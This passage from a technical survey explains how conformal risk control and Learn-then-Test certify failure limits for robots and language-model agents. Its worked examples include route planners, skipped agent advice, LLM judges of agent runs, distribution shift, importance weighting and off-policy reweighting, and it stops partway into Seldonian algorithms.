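| One translation, no guarantee | 22.7% | 88.5% |
| 25% limit | 22.9% | 89.5% |
| 20% limit | 16.4% | 86.3% |
| 15% limit | 13.5% | 84.6% |
| 10% limit | 0% | 0% |

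At the 15% limit, the method cut the error rate by about nine percentage points and the share of requirements that received a controller by about four. The limit applies to all requirements, including those the system declines. About 16% of the issued controllers had a wrong formula.

At the 10% limit, no value of k passed, so the system declined everything. Combining more of the language model's translations helps only if at least one has the intended meaning or the combination happens to imply it. Increasing k from 1 to 10 only raised the share of satisfiable formulas that guarantee the intended behaviour from 72.6% to 82.2%.

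### Choosing routes for damaged robots

Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, applied conformal risk control to simulated four-legged (Go2) and two-legged (H1) robots with weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. After two fairly safe test walks, a planner chooses among three routes or declines the mission. The certified loss for one robot is the share of its missions in which the planner chooses an infeasible route. Calibration used 100 robots of each model, with each robot as one data point.

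The planner requires a safety margin before it accepts a route. A larger margin can make the planner switch to a route that turns out to be infeasible, so the loss isn't monotone in the margin. Iqbal and Kumar therefore calibrate on the running maximum of the loss.

They compared planners that predict each route's outcome with one that learns only which route to choose. As the limit tightens, the planners that predict outcomes can switch to a safer route, while the other can only decline to act. The results below are for a 5% limit, averaged over 20 splits of the other 300 robots into 200 for training and 100 for calibration.

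| Planner | Go2: infeasible choices | Go2: missions declined | H1: infeasible choices | H1: missions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts success on each type of terrain | 2.8% | 7.7% | 4.1% | 36.4% |
| Predicts whether each route is feasible | 2.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 34.9% |
| Learns only which route to choose | 3.5% | 31.8% | 4.5% | 56.6% |

Training the third planner with penalties for infeasible choices narrowed the gap, but the best penalty depended on the risk limit. Stricter limits reduced the performance of every planner. At a 2% limit, the first planner declined 60% of the H1's missions.

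For the H1, the rate of infeasible choices reached 5.7% in one split with the terrain-based planner and 5.8% in one split with the planner that learns only which route to choose. A single split can exceed 5% without violating the guarantee, which limits only the average over calibration draws and new robots. The averages over the 20 splits were 4.1% and 4.5%.

A Hoeffding–Bentkus test would certify a 5% limit for a particular calibrated planner at δ = 0.1 only if the average loss over the 100 robots were at most about 1.1%. Conformal risk control allows about 4%. The 20 splits used the same 100 test robots, so they probably understate how much the rate would vary with new robots.

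A route is labeled "feasible" if the robot crossed every part of it in each of two trials, so the label is itself uncertain. Suppose a route has three parts and the robot has an 85% chance of crossing each. Its chance of completing the route is 61%, below the 70% that Iqbal and Kumar require, but it would pass both trials of all three parts 38% of the time. The guarantee therefore limits the choice of routes that failed a trial, but doesn't directly limit falls or failed missions.

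### Skipping another agent's message

In some systems, one language model receives advice from another before it answers. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the first model skip the advice when its own confidence is high enough. The certified risk is the share of questions answered without advice on which the advice would have changed the answer, and its limit is 5%.

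Measuring this risk does not require the correct answers, so the developer can calibrate on ordinary questions. The multiple-choice tests used 448, 1,366 or 6,000 calibration questions, depending on the benchmark. Li and colleagues tested 20 thresholds at a level of 0.001 each, which caps the chance of a false certificate at 2%. To pass, a threshold needs at least 135 skipped questions, even if none of their answers changed. If no threshold passes, the system always waits for the advice.

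In one test on science questions, the model skipped 68% of the messages and changed its answer on 1.9% of those questions. It kept 3.24 of the 3.41 percentage points of accuracy that the advice added. In a separate speed test, skipping saved an average of 419 milliseconds per question. In each of eleven tests on new questions, the 95% upper bound on the rate of changed answers was below 5%. The method couldn't certify skipping on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems.

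A limit on changed answers does not ensure that the advice remains useful. If the model skips 68% of messages and 5% of those answers change, accuracy could fall by 0.68 × 5 = 3.4 percentage points, almost the advice's whole benefit. The researchers therefore offer an optional second test, which limits the share of all questions on which the model skipped advice that would have corrected a mistake. A threshold must pass both tests at the same level, as in Learn-then-Test with two risks.

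The second test needs few labels because it depends only on skipped questions with changed answers. In three of the six cases where advice helped, a later analysis found that 7 to 12 labels were enough to limit the loss to one percentage point. The total number of questions matters more, because at a level of 0.001, a one-point limit requires at least 688 calibration questions even if skipping never loses a correction.

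### Replacing human reviewers

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, use a small language model to judge whether other agents have completed their tasks. The system marks a run as a failure if the judge's score is low enough and as a success if it is high enough. People review only the remaining runs. The researchers certify the risk of rejecting a success and the risk of accepting a failure separately, each at δ = 0.05. Most of their results concern rejections.

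With a 10% limit on wrong rejections, the system could automatically reject 29.7% of runs on one set of tool-use tasks and 58.5% on one set of web tasks. People would still have to review the rest. On new tasks, about 1% of the automatic rejections were wrong for tool use and about 3% to 4% were wrong for the web.

These certificates are approximate. Several agents had attempted each task, so the runs were not independent. The researchers therefore repeatedly sampled whole tasks with replacement and recalculated the error rate each time. A threshold passed if the error rate stayed within the limit in nearly all of these samples. The researchers checked 40 thresholds and used a Bonferroni correction to account for the multiple tests.

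This bootstrap test has no finite-sample guarantee, and it fails when the data contain no errors. Every resample then has an error rate of zero, so the threshold passes the test however few tasks there are. Suppose the judge is wrong on just over 10% of tasks, and all attempts at a task are either right or wrong together. In a sample of 20 such tasks, the judge would make no errors about 12% of the time, and the test would then wrongly certify it.

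Gan and colleagues report that their method broke its guarantee in at most 1% of simulated trials, and that methods with a finite-sample guarantee certified nothing on real data. One reason those methods certified nothing is the number of thresholds. With a Bonferroni correction for 40 thresholds, an exact test on one run per task needs at least 64 rejected runs with no errors. The test sets had only 84 tool-use tasks and 68 web tasks, so rejecting 30% of the tool-use runs and 59% of the web runs would give about 25 and 40 rejected runs. A single threshold chosen on separate tasks would need 29 such runs with no errors.

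The evidence that the grouping of runs must be taken into account is also weaker than it looks. On one collection, the ordinary exact binomial method, which ignores grouping, selected a threshold whose error rate exceeded a 20% limit in 17.5% of resamples. But this check favours the new method, which uses the same kind of resampling to choose its thresholds. The ordinary method also did not fail in the simulations designed to make it fail, where the true error rate was known.

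### One limit is still the norm

The table compares the main certificates in the six studies. The last column shows how much work remained for a person, an expert or another model.

| Application | Calibration data | Guarantee | Main limit | Work not automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that ask about intentions | 400 scenarios | LTT, δ = 0.01 | Missed action: 15% or 25% | 0–87% of tasks needed help |
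| Robot arm with an expert | 200 runs | LTT, δ = 0.05 | Task failure: 20–65% | 14–66% of actions came from the expert |
| Controllers from written requirements | 300 requirements | CRC, on average | Controller from a wrong formula: 15% | 15% of requirements declined |
| Damaged walking robots | 100 robots | CRC, on average | Infeasible route: 5% | 7–57% of missions declined |
| Skipping advice | 448–6,000 questions | LTT, δ = 0.02 | Changed answers among those skipped: 5% | 32% of questions still used advice in the science test |
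| Judging agent runs | Tasks with several runs each | Bootstrap, approximate | Wrong rejection: 10% | 42–70% of runs left to people |

Many of these limits are too loose for tasks where a failure could cause serious harm, and the robot studies had too little data to certify much stricter ones. To certify a 1% limit on missed actions at δ = 0.01, RCIP would need at least 459 scenarios without a miss, even for a single setting. For a 1% failure limit with ten thresholds, Liu and colleagues would need 528 runs without a failure. They usually set their success targets at least five percentage points above the model's success rate alone, so the limits reflect what the system could achieve rather than how much failure a user could tolerate.

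Of the six studies, only those by Lidard and colleagues and by Li and colleagues require one setting to pass tests for two risks, and the main results of both rely on a single limit. None of the six certifies three limits together, which the refund shop would need.

Certifying a second limit would often need no extra runs. Liu and colleagues, for example, had already recorded the number of requests in every run. When π₀-FAST worked on one part of LIBERO, the expert chose 44.6% of its actions. If the rate was the same in the 200 calibration runs, they could also have used those records to certify that the expert would choose at most about 56% of actions, even after correcting for ten thresholds.

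## What can still be proved when deployment differs from calibration?

The guarantees so far apply only to runs from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Suppose the refund shop calibrates in spring, when it doesn't offer refunds to gift cards, and starts offering them in December. The agent could send every gift-card refund to the wrong account, and nothing in the spring runs would show it.

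Without some limit on the shift, no method can give a useful guarantee. The same spring could be followed by a December with similar requests, or by one in which every request is a gift-card refund and every run is unsafe. The calibration data have the same distribution in both cases, so a method issues a certificate equally often in both. In the second case every certificate is false, so at δ = 0.1 a method that is valid for any shift can issue one at most 10% of the time. It must therefore withhold a certificate from even a perfect agent at least 90% of the time. The only exceptions are settings that are safe by design, such as handing every request to staff.

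### Limiting the total variation distance

One way to limit the shift is to assume that no event becomes much more or less likely. The total variation distance between the calibration distribution P and the deployment distribution Q is the largest such change:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the deployment risk exceeds the calibration risk by at most the total variation distance TV(P, Q). The expected loss is the average, over cut-offs t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. Each of these probabilities changes by at most TV(P, Q) between calibration and deployment, so their average does too.

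A user who trusts that the distance is at most ε can therefore run Learn-then-Test (LTT) with the limit α − ε. Any setting with a calibration risk of at most α − ε has a deployment risk of at most α, so the error level δ stays the same. The table shows the effect on a 5% limit at δ = 0.1.

| Total variation distance | Limit to certify on calibration runs | Fewest clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 45 |
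| 1% | 4% | 57 |
| 2% | 3% | 76 |
| 4% | 1% | 230 |
| 5% or more | none | no number is enough |

The same subtraction works for conformal risk control (CRC). Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound that adds up n distances, one for each calibration run. With 199 runs and a distance of 0.01 for each, the sum is 1.99, so the bound is uninformative for a loss that can't exceed 1. If the calibration runs are independent draws from one distribution, a single distance is enough, because only the next run's distribution differs once the calibration data have fixed the threshold. The expected loss is then at most α + 0.01.

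Small changes at each step can add up over a long run. Suppose that a run has 20 steps and the distribution of requests stays the same, but the distribution of what comes next changes by up to 1% at each step, whatever has happened so far. One can then simulate a calibration run and a deployment run together so that, if they have matched so far, they match at the next step with probability at least 99%. They match through all 20 steps with probability at least 0.99²⁰, so the distance between the distributions of whole runs is at most 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. It equals this bound if each step in deployment has a 1% chance of producing an error message that never appeared in calibration. To keep the whole-run distance within 2%, each step could change by only about 0.1%.

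ε is hard to determine. A classifier that can tell calibration runs from deployment runs gives a lower limit on the distance, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the distance is small. The user usually needs outside knowledge to set an upper limit. For example, if the shop knows that a new sales channel supplies at most 3% of requests and nothing else has changed, the distance is at most 3%.

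### Robust limits for other kinds of shift

Total variation treats rare and common events alike. An allowance of four percentage points is small for a 50% failure rate but large for a 1% rate. Other measures of distance use the likelihood ratio w, which is how many times more probable a run is in deployment than in calibration. An f-divergence is an average of the form

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[ f(w) ],

where E_P averages over calibration runs and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. *Robust Validation* (2020) considers all distributions within a chosen divergence of the calibration distribution, called a ball, and constructs prediction sets that are valid for every one of them. Taking f(w) = w ln w gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(w) = ½(w − 1)² gives a form of the chi-square divergence.

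A divergence limit ρ also limits the failure rate in deployment, because reducing a detailed outcome to "failed" or "did not fail" can't increase the divergence. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) uses this fact to prove its guarantee. For Kullback–Leibler divergence, a failure rate of p in calibration and q in deployment must satisfy h(q, p) ≤ ρ, where h is the function in the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value. With ρ = 0.01, a deployment limit of 5% requires a calibration rate of at most 2.5%, and the minimum number of clean runs rises from 45 to 92. A divergence of 0.01 is about what results when one group grows from 10% to 14.5% of requests and nothing else changes. It also allows a total variation distance of up to about 7%, so the total variation bound alone could not certify the 5% limit.

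For the chi-square form, the deployment failure rate is at most p + √(2ρp(1 − p)). The square-root term shrinks as failures become rarer, but more slowly than the failure rate p.

These divergences require every possible deployment run to be possible in calibration too, and a harmless change can violate this requirement. Suppose every calibration run costs a whole number of dollars, and the provider then adds a ten-cent fee. No deployment cost then equals any calibration cost, so the total variation distance is 1, but the average cost loss rises by at most 0.005. *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (2024) uses an f-divergence ball for systems calibrated in a simulator and deployed elsewhere, and mentions a version with the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which tolerates small shifts like this.

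Considering every distribution in a ball can be too pessimistic, because the worst one puts its extra probability on the failures. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) restricts the likelihood ratio to follow a known order. For instance, the shop might assume that December can only shift requests towards larger amounts. The paper also bounds the error from estimating the worst-case risk on a finite sample. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) uses divergence balls to train a model for the worst case, rather than to certify an existing one.

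If the shift only changes the shares of groups that the shop can name, a simpler method is to certify the 5% limit within every group. Any mixture of these groups then has a risk of at most 5%. At δ = 0.1 this takes at least 45 clean runs from each group. As with several risks, the shop doesn't have to divide δ among the groups.

### Weighting runs when the shift is known

When the user knows how the distribution changes, the calibration runs can be weighted to match deployment. The simplest case is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for a given input does not. For the refund agent, the input is the request. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of request x in calibration and deployment, and let w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The deployment risk is

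Σ q(x) E[L | x] = Σ p(x) w(x) E[L | x] = E_P[ w(X) L ].

The first expression holds because E[L | x], the expected loss on a given request, is the same in both distributions. The second multiplies and divides by p(x), which must be positive wherever q(x) is. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the same derivation for continuous inputs.

The agent described earlier takes unsafe actions in 41% of requests in one language and 1% of all other requests. If that language's share of requests rises from 10% in calibration to 30% in deployment, its requests get a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3 and the others get 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. The weighted risk is 0.1 × 3 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.78 × 0.01 ≈ 13%, compared with 5% in calibration.

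The covariate shift assumption excludes many real changes. If fraudsters learn to write requests that look like ordinary ones, the same text becomes more dangerous, and weights based on the text can't correct for this. If the agent changes, the weights have to account for its actions as well as the requests.

Kimura and Hino also describe target shift, in which the share of each outcome changes but the distribution of inputs for a given outcome does not. Suppose 2% of requests are fraudulent in calibration, and a detector flags 80% of fraudulent requests and 5% of honest ones. If it flags 9.5% of requests in deployment, the fraudulent share f must satisfy 0.80f + 0.05(1 − f) = 0.095, so f is 6%. Calibration runs with fraudulent requests then get a weight of 0.06/0.02 = 3, and the others get 0.94/0.98. The shop needs labels for calibration runs but not for deployment runs.

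### Weighted conformal risk control

Angelopoulos and colleagues give two weighted versions of CRC. If the weights are known and never exceed W, the user can multiply every loss by its weight and pick the least cautious threshold with

( w₁ℓ₁(λ) + … + w_nℓ_n(λ) + W ) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The weighted losses are still monotone and lie between 0 and W, so the original proof applies to them. By the identity above, their expected value is the deployment risk. If no run fails, the rule requires n ≥ W/α − 1 runs. For a 5% limit (α = 0.05), that is 19 runs without a shift (W = 1) and 199 runs with W = 10.

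The second version works for covariate shift even if the weights have no upper bound. It looks at the next request x before choosing the threshold, and replaces the rule with

( w₁ℓ₁(λ) + … + w_nℓ_n(λ) + w(x) ) / ( w₁ + … + w_n + w(x) ) ≤ α.

The proof follows that of ordinary CRC, except that the n + 1 runs are no longer equally likely to be the deployment run. If the runs are shuffled, the probability that run i came from deployment is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. An imaginary rule that uses all n + 1 runs and keeps their weighted average loss within α therefore keeps the expected loss on the deployment run within α.

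Requests that were rare in calibration get a stricter threshold. Suppose 199 calibration runs have weights that add up to 199. The weights of the unsafe runs may total at most about 9.2 if the next request has weight 0.78, but only 7.1 if it has weight 3. If its weight is above about 10.5, no threshold passes even when no calibration run was unsafe, and the agent must use its most cautious setting.

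Both versions control only the average over calibration draws. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds Under Covariate Shift* derives high-probability bounds for weighted conformal prediction, and these depend on how severe the shift is.

### Weighted p-values for Learn-then-Test

For LTT, the user can divide each weighted loss wL by W, which gives a loss between 0 and 1. The calibration risk of this new loss is the deployment risk divided by W, so the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value can test it against the limit α/W. The exact binomial formula doesn't apply directly, because the new losses aren't all 0 or 1.

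| Largest weight W | Fewest clean runs for LTT, δ = 0.1 | Fewest clean runs for CRC with bounded weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 19 |
| 2 | 91 | 39 |
| 5 | 230 | 99 |
| 10 | 460 | 199 |
| 50 | 2,302 | 999 |

At least part of the increase reflects a real risk. With W = 10, the agent might always fail on a type of request that makes up just over 0.5% of the calibration distribution and just over 5% of the deployment distribution. There is about an 80% chance that 45 calibration runs would include no request of this type.

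When no run fails, knowing the individual weights doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. If the user knows only that no weight exceeds 10, the deployment risk is at most ten times the calibration risk, so the user must certify a 0.5% limit on unweighted runs. This also takes 460 runs without a failure. The weights help once some runs fail. Suppose 40 of 2,000 runs fail, and the weights of those 40 average 1. The weighted p-value for the 5% limit is 0.079, which is below δ = 0.1, so the agent passes. Without the individual weights, a calibration failure rate of 2% could mean a deployment failure rate of up to 20%, so the agent does not pass.

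Another method, rejection sampling, keeps each calibration run with probability w/W and discards the rest. A run of type x is drawn and kept with probability p(x) × w(x)/W = q(x)/W, so the kept runs are independent draws from the deployment distribution. The user can then apply ordinary LTT, including the exact binomial test. On average, only n/W runs remain, and *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) warns that this can leave a small sample when the shift is severe. As with splitting the data, the user must do the random selection only once.

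In *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025) extended LTT by weighting the calibration losses directly. They tested it on simulated fraud detection, where they limited false alarms, and on image classification, where they limited the share of answer sets without the right label. Direct weighting was consistently less conservative than rejection sampling, so it missed fewer frauds and produced smaller answer sets.

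### Effective sample size

The largest weight determines the minimum number of clean runs, but the precision of a weighted average depends on all the weights. A common summary is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²).

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal. Otherwise, it is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would give an average with the same variance. The table shows three shifts for 1,000 calibration runs.

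| Share of runs with the large weight | Large weight | Weight of the other runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.78 | 692 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.91 | 550 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.53 | 190 |

This is only a planning aid, like the formula for repeated attempts at a task. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a finite-sample bound under covariate shift that depends on the sum of squared weights.

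Variable weights also make estimates less stable. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023) simulated shifts from mild to strong. As the shift grew, only the weighted methods' estimates stayed conservative on average, but they also varied much more.

The effective sample size for the whole dataset can be misleading if the agent handles only some requests. Suppose that, in the last row of the table, the agent hands every request with a weight of 10 to staff. The 950 requests it handles all have the same weight, so the effective sample size for its failure rate on them is 950, not 190. In one family of simulations in *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), the number of labelled examples required had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a measure based on the weights of accepted cases, but only 0.03 with the measure based on all cases.

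### When the weights are estimated

The proofs above use the true weights, which a user rarely knows. Users usually estimate them by training a classifier to tell deployment requests from calibration requests, which requires no outcome labels. If the training data contain equal numbers of both and the classifier gives a request a 75% chance of coming from deployment, the request's estimated weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

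Aldirawi and colleagues show that, for a fixed setting and a loss between 0 and 1, using estimated weights ŵ instead of the true weights w changes the calculated risk by at most E_P|ŵ − w|, the average absolute error in the weights. If this average is at most 0.02, testing against a 3% risk limit is still enough to enforce a 5% limit. But the average is unknown because it depends on w. Aldirawi and colleagues don't prove a finite-sample guarantee for settings chosen with estimated weights, which they leave to future work. Unless the user can bound the error in the weights, the certificate is only approximate, even if the p-value formula is exact.

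Kimura and Hino report that estimates of the likelihood ratio become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart. Capping large weights makes the average more stable but can understate the risk. If 1% of calibration runs have a weight of 10 and the cap is 5, the calculation can miss up to 0.01 × (10 − 5) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points of risk, which equals the entire limit on unsafe actions.

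Estimation is even harder with complex inputs. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) say in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* that it can be prohibitive for data such as images. They propose a method for prediction sets to address this, prove that it reaches the desired reliability up to a small error term, and report that it outperformed existing methods on tasks that included image classification and multiple-choice questions for a language model.

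In some simulations, weights estimated with a classifier kept both the joint and the conditional risk under control. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* tested them on three unknown shifts, ranging from a simple logistic one to one with two separate peaks.

Liu and colleagues obtained much worse results for a harder guarantee. Their system must answer at least a minimum share of deployment questions, and at most a share α of its answers may be wrong. They compared methods on 1,024 simulated configurations.

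| Method | Configurations certified | Configurations with significantly too many broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights with an allowance for error | 8 | 0 |
| Robust limit over a range of weights | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated weights treated as true | not a valid certificate | 662 |

The second method assumes that the shift changes only the shares of groups fixed in advance, so the error in the weights can be bounded. Using that bound causes the large drop from 583 to 8. Liu and colleagues also prove that if the user knows only a maximum weight, no method can match the performance possible with known weights, whatever the sample size. On real data, with calibration on the question set SQuAD and deployment on NewsQA, their method did not certify anything. A later analysis suggested that no available threshold could have met both requirements.

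### Prompt Risk Control

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applies several of these ideas to language models. Each setting is a prompt, meaning the instructions and examples added to a user's query. The method computes an upper bound on a chosen risk for every candidate prompt and keeps the prompts whose bound is below the limit. For average losses, it uses LTT with Hoeffding or Hoeffding–Bentkus bounds.

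An average can hide very bad results for a few users, so the method can also limit three other quantities:

- **Value at risk:** the loss that a chosen share of responses, such as 92.5%, does not exceed.
- **Conditional value at risk:** the average loss over the worst share of responses, such as the worst 5%.
- **Gini coefficient:** a measure of how unevenly losses are spread among users, which is 0 when they all have the same loss.

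To bound them, the method computes an upper bound on every quantile of the loss distribution at once. The simplest version, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, raises each quantile level by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.1, this is 3.4 percentage points, so the measured 93.4th percentile is an upper bound on the true 90th. This bound is crude for the worst 5% of runs because it uses the maximum loss for 3.4 of those 5 percentage points, or about two-thirds of the runs. The Berk–Jones bound, which the researchers also used, is tighter at the extremes.

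The extension to covariate shift uses scored queries from one distribution and unscored queries from another.

1. A classifier provides an interval for the weight of every possible query. With probability at least 1 − δ_w, all the intervals contain the true weights.
2. Rejection sampling with the midpoints of these intervals selects a sample that resembles deployment.
3. The method computes an upper bound on the loss quantiles for this sample, with error level δ.
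4. It loosens the bound to allow for the remaining error in the weights.
5. It uses the loosened bound to limit the chosen risk.

The final bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_w. Its finite-sample guarantee depends on the first step, where intervals that cover every query require some assumption about how the weights vary, because no sample contains every possible query.

The experiments used models that are now several generations old. On programming tasks with CodeLlama-7b, 500 validation examples and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound on the average error was tighter than the simple Hoeffding bound. With Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, the researchers compared 20 chatbot prompts on 3,500 queries and required 92.5% of responses to have a toxicity score of at most 0.05. The prompt with the most helpful responses failed this requirement on test data, while the best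 prompt that had passed the test met it. For summaries of patients' questions, limiting the Gini coefficient made the losses more even but lowered the average quality.

The shift experiment used 40,000 scored queries from ordinary chatbot data and 38,961 unscored queries that people had written to provoke harmful responses. It bounded the median toxicity score for one prompt, with δ = δ_w = 0.05.

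| Quantity | Median toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Bound that ignored the shift | 0.00078 |
| Bound that allowed for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Value measured on test data | 0.00083 |

The first bound failed, but only by 0.00005. The second held but was almost 19 times the measured value, so these results are weak evidence of practical benefit. A bound on the median also does not limit toxicity in the worst half of the responses, which is usually what matters for hostile queries.

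### One shift and several risks

A shift can affect each risk differently. Suppose requests without an order number make up 20% of the refund shop's calibration runs but 60% of its runs in December, when many people return gifts. The agent pays the wrong account more often on these requests, but they cost less to handle.

| Risk | With order number | Without order number | Calibration | December | Limit |
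|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 2% | 8% | 3.2% | 5.6% | 5% |
| Task failure | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| Cost loss | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.248 | 0.224 | 0.30 |

Two of the three limits still hold in December, but the joint certificate is now false because it requires all three to hold. Monitoring costs and failed tasks alone would not reveal the problem, because neither gets worse.

The total variation distance here is 0.4, so subtracting it from any of the three limits would leave no positive limit to certify. Weighting is more precise. Requests without an order number get a weight of 3 and the others get 0.5. The same weights apply to all three losses because they depend only on the request. The shop computes a weighted p-value for each risk and compares the largest with the cut-off, as in ordinary LTT.

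If the confidence intervals for the weights are all correct, they are correct for every risk at once. When this happens with probability at least 1 − δ_w, the three limits hold jointly with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_w. The shop subtracts δ_w only once, however many risks it adds.

Some changes affect only one loss and can be handled without weights. If the provider raises its prices but the agent behaves as before, the shop can recalculate the cost of each recorded run at the new prices and repeat the cost test. It must keep the same rule for choosing a setting, and any threshold whose cost now exceeds the limit loses its certificate, even if its other two risks haven't changed.

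## What if the certified setting changes the agent's own policy?

Some shifts come from outside the agent, such as new customers or new prices. A setting can also cause a shift, because an agent that acts differently produces different runs. Whether the old records are still useful depends on what the setting does.

### Settings that filter and settings that act

The refund agent's confidence threshold is only a filter that decides who handles a request before the agent changes anything. The shop can therefore compute all three losses at every threshold from one set of records, provided that staff work equally well however many requests they receive. A cap on tool calls can also work as a filter if the agent doesn't know about the cap and the shop knows what happens after the run stops. A run capped at 15 calls then matches the first 15 calls of a longer recorded run.

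Other settings change what the agent does partway through a run. Suppose the agent asks the customer to confirm an account number whenever its confidence in the number is below a second threshold. In one recorded run, it didn't ask. With a higher threshold it would have asked, but nobody knows what the customer would have replied or what the agent would have done next. The same problem arises with a new prompt, a different sampling temperature or further training, because each changes the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation.

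The simplest remedy is to run the agent again at each setting. This requires no new theory, but it takes many more runs. With a 5% limit, δ = 0.1 and a Bonferroni correction for 100 settings, a filter needs at least 135 clean runs, and the same runs can be used for every setting. If the settings change the agent's actions, each one needs its own 135 runs, for a total of at least 13,500. Liu and colleagues took this approach, running 200 robot tasks at each of ten thresholds. Testing the settings in a fixed order takes fewer runs, because only the settings up to the first one that fails its test have to be run, with at least 45 runs for each.

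Fresh runs on real customers may expose them to unsafe settings. A simulator avoids this, but the certificate then applies only to simulated runs. To extend it to deployment, the shop needs an upper bound on the total variation distance between simulated and real runs, and it must subtract that bound from the limit.

### The weight of a run

The remaining option is to reweight the old runs. Weights are usually hard to find because nobody knows how the world has changed, but here only the policy changes, and the developer may know it exactly.

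Let x_t be what the agent observes at step t, a_t its action, and h_t everything it has seen and done before that action. Under a policy π, the probability of a run with T steps is

p(x₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × p(x₂ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × … × π(a_T | h_T) × p(x_T₊₁ | h_T, a_T).

The factors p describe the environment, including customers, databases and other agents. They are unknown, but they are the same under the old and the new policy, so they cancel when one probability is divided by the other:

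w = [π_new(a₁ | h₁) / π_old(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | h_T) / π_old(a_T | h_T)].

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) derives this product for groups of agents in which only some change their policies. The records must include the actions of the agents that change. Otherwise, several actions could account for the same next state, and the environment's factors would no longer cancel. The old policy must also give nonzero probability to every action the new one might take.

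The product grows quickly. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, the run's weight is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. If 38 is the largest possible weight, certifying a 5% limit at δ = 0.1 with weighted Learn-then-Test (LTT) takes at least 1,765 clean runs, compared with 45 when the policy stays the same.

The average loss of precision can be milder than this worst case. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The average squared ratio of new to old probabilities is (1.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 1.04 per step. Over 20 steps this compounds to 1.04²⁰, or about 2.2, so a thousand old runs give about as much precision as 456 fresh ones. But over 200 steps the factor is about 2,550, and a thousand old runs give less precision than one fresh run.

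### What conformal off-policy prediction can do

Conformal off-policy prediction uses such weights to predict the outcome of a new policy from runs of an old one. Kuipers and colleagues describe earlier methods that predict one number, such as the total reward, for a single agent. Their own method predicts a region that should contain the future paths of all agents with 95% probability.

The size of this region depends on the weight of the run being predicted, which is unknown until the run happens. The method therefore uses the largest weight that any path in the region could have, which it estimates by sampling from a learned model of the environment. The weights of the recorded runs are exact, but if the estimated maximum is too low, the region will be too small, so the guarantee is approximate in practice.

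In one experiment, three simulated agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and one of them became increasingly likely to move down. The method kept its 95% coverage until this bias reached 20%, while ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage much sooner. At larger shifts, up to 6.6% of the predicted regions were unbounded, so they ruled out nothing. In a racing simulator with predictions only four steps ahead, coverage under the strongest reported shift was 95.5%, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary method. Kuipers and colleagues left out results for still larger shifts, where the weights can grow extremely large and the regions can become trivial.

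These regions describe a policy that someone has already chosen. Picking the policy whose region looks safest reintroduces the selection problem.

### Why language-model agents are harder

A language model writes each action as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a run contains 1,000 tokens and the new version gives each of them 1.01 times its old probability, the run's weight is about 21,000. Treating the tool call as the action would avoid some of this growth, but many different texts can lead to the same tool call, and summing their probabilities is rarely practical.

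Developers often don't have the probabilities. The shop needs the probability that the old model gave each action it took, and the probability that the new model gives the same action in the same situation. A company that rents its model may receive only the text. Weighting also fails if the old model always chose its most likely action, because any different action the new model takes had zero probability under the old one.

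A cruder method works for such deterministic agents. The shop checks whether the new version would take the same action in each recorded situation. If the actions match at every step of a run, the new version would have produced the same run. The shop counts every run with a different action as a failure, which can only overstate the new version's risk. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recorded runs are unsafe and the new version acts differently in 15 of the others. The total of 35 failures is below the 40 that the exact binomial test allows for a 5% limit at δ = 0.1, so the new version passes. The method is useful for small changes but not for a thorough retraining.

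### Seldonian algorithms

Reinforcement learning has an older answer, which tests one new policy instead of many settings. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call a learning algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

P( g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ_i for every i from 1 to m.

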